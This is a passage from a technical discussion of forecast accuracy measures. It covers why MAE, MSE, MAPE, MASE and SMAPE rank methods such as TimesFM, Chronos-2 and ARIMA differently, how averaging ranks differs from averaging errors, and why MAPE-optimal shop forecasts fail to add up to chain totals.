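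The pretrained models probably fall because their point forecasts are close to medians, which suit MAE. In *Foundation or Formula?*, the simulation study of TimesFM-3, all three forecast too low on intermittent demand, as a median does. If the trained models minimised squared error, their forecasts would instead suit squared-error measures. The comparison would then have a flaw that Hewamalage and colleagues criticise in their guide to evaluation pitfalls, because only some of the methods would be designed to minimise the error used to score them.

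Agreement between MAE and MSE also depends on how the results are averaged. The same model is best on both measures in five of the eight groups when models are compared by average rank, but in only two when they are compared by average error. Some of the top models are nearly tied. In one group, PatchTST has an average MSE of 2.538 and CrossFormer 2.544.

In the group with a strong trend, weak seasonality and low predictability, MSEs range from 565 to 1,208, while no model exceeds 15 in any other group. That group contributes about 97% of TimesFM-2.5's total MSE over the eight groups. TimesFM-2.5 therefore has the lowest simple average, 73.0 against CrossFormer's 75.4, although it has the lowest MSE only in that group.

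### Average errors and average ranks

Even with a single measure, the winner can depend on whether the analyst averages errors or ranks. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, compared 13 forecasting methods on seven groups of series, including Wikipedia page views, weather and exchange rates. In four groups, the method with the lowest average MASE also had the best average rank. In the other three, the contest was close and a different method had the best average rank. For monthly page views, Chronos-2 had the lowest average MASE, but its average rank was 5.20, compared with 5.15 for Moirai-2.

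One faulty series had a far larger effect, raising its group's average MASE to around a million for two neural networks. The series, one of 47 in the group, recorded hydroelectric generation in a Danish electricity region without hydroelectric plants. Its values were nearly constant, so the divisor of its MASE was close to zero. Removing it did not change the conclusions from ranks. However, ranks discard the size of each difference, so a method that wins narrowly on nine series and fails disastrously on the tenth can still have the best average rank.

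Moghadasi and Ghaderi cite Kolassa's 2020 commentary as their reason for reporting four measures, although Kolassa advises against evaluating one point forecast with several measures. His objection applies only to MASE and SMAPE, because the other two measures score the predictive distribution.

### The reordering in the TimesFM-3 simulation

For one seasonal process in the TimesFM-3 simulation, the same forecast wins on both MAPE and MASE if MASE is averaged over the four series lengths. *Foundation or Formula?* reports different winners and attributes the change to MAPE's asymmetry, but its MAPE table has one figure per process, covering all four lengths, whereas its MASE table lists each length separately.

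| Method | MASE, 24 observations | 48 | 96 | 200 | Average MASE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 2.36 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.32 | 1.30 | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.23 | 2.80 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 2.28 | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.27 | 2.86 |

ARIMA failed to detect the season in the shortest series, which raised its average. The other three methods rank in the same order on both measures. Pooling series of different lengths therefore explains the reordering without invoking asymmetry or the different weights that MAPE and MASE give to individual series.

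The same check works for the other processes. MAPE is defined for eight of the nine, and on six of those it ranks all six methods exactly as average MASE does. The winner differs on only one, a drifting process. A combination of three classical methods wins there on average MASE, with 4.26 against 4.31 for TimesFM-3, but TimesFM-3 wins on MAPE, with 9.21 against 9.39. Most of these series stay around 100 and typical errors are a few per cent, so the two measures should rarely rank the methods differently.

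On the ninth process, intermittent demand, MAPE is undefined and the other measures rank the methods very differently. At every series length, TimesFM-3 came first of the six methods on MASE, fifth on RMSSE and last on SMAPE. The naive forecast came last on RMSSE but first on SMAPE, scoring 84% to 87%, compared with 192% to 199% for TimesFM-3. The naive forecast often repeats an exact zero. When the next value is also zero, SMAPE counts that forecast as perfect but gives the maximum error to a forecast even slightly above zero.

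Each of those averages covers 200 series, more than twice as many as Armstrong and Collopy had when their measures converged. Adding series reduces chance disagreement between measures, but not disagreement that arises because the measures have different optimal forecasts. Rankings therefore tend to agree when predictive distributions are roughly symmetric, actual values are far from zero and the results cover many series. They tend to differ on skewed or intermittent data, however many series there are. A ranking from one short series can change with the measure because of chance or different optimal forecasts.

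### Forecasts that have to add up

Retailers often need forecasts for each shop and for the whole chain, and usually want the shop forecasts to add up to the total. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) extends Kolassa's argument to this case. The mean of a sum always equals the sum of the means, so forecasts that minimise squared error add up. The medians that minimise MAE and the weighted medians that minimise MAPE usually don't.

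Suppose two shops each sell an average of 2 tonnes of flour a week, and their sales follow the same skewed gamma distribution. The table adds the best forecast for each shop and compares the sum with the best forecast of the total, for three correlations between the shops' sales.

| Measure | Best forecast for each shop | Sum of the two | Best total, correlation 0.78 | Best total, correlation 0 | Best total, correlation −0.66 |
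|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| MAE | 1.68 | 3.36 | 3.42 | 3.67 | 3.83 |
| MAPE | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.67 | 2.67 | 3.56 |

When the shops' sales are independent, the MAPE-optimal forecast of total sales is almost twice the sum of the MAPE-optimal shop forecasts. High sales at one shop partly offset low sales at the other, so the total is less spread out relative to its mean, and MAPE's downward bias shrinks. A warehouse that added up the shop forecasts would order 1.39 tonnes when expected demand is 4 tonnes.

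The paper's claim that MAPE-optimal forecasts never add up is slightly too strong. If both shops always sold the same amount, the total would be exactly twice either shop's sales, and the best forecast for the total would be twice the best forecast for either shop. The paper also overstates its case that squared error is the only suitable measure, because any score that Gneiting showed to be consistent for the mean would also produce forecasts that add up.

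A method that adjusts its forecasts to make them add up may improve its RMSE but raise its MAPE for the shops, the total or both. If methods are ranked by MAPE, it can then lose to one that makes no such adjustment because it met the retailer's requirement. The paper recommends MSE or RMSE for forecasts that must add up, or MAE if the distributions are symmetric, which daily sales of single products rarely are.
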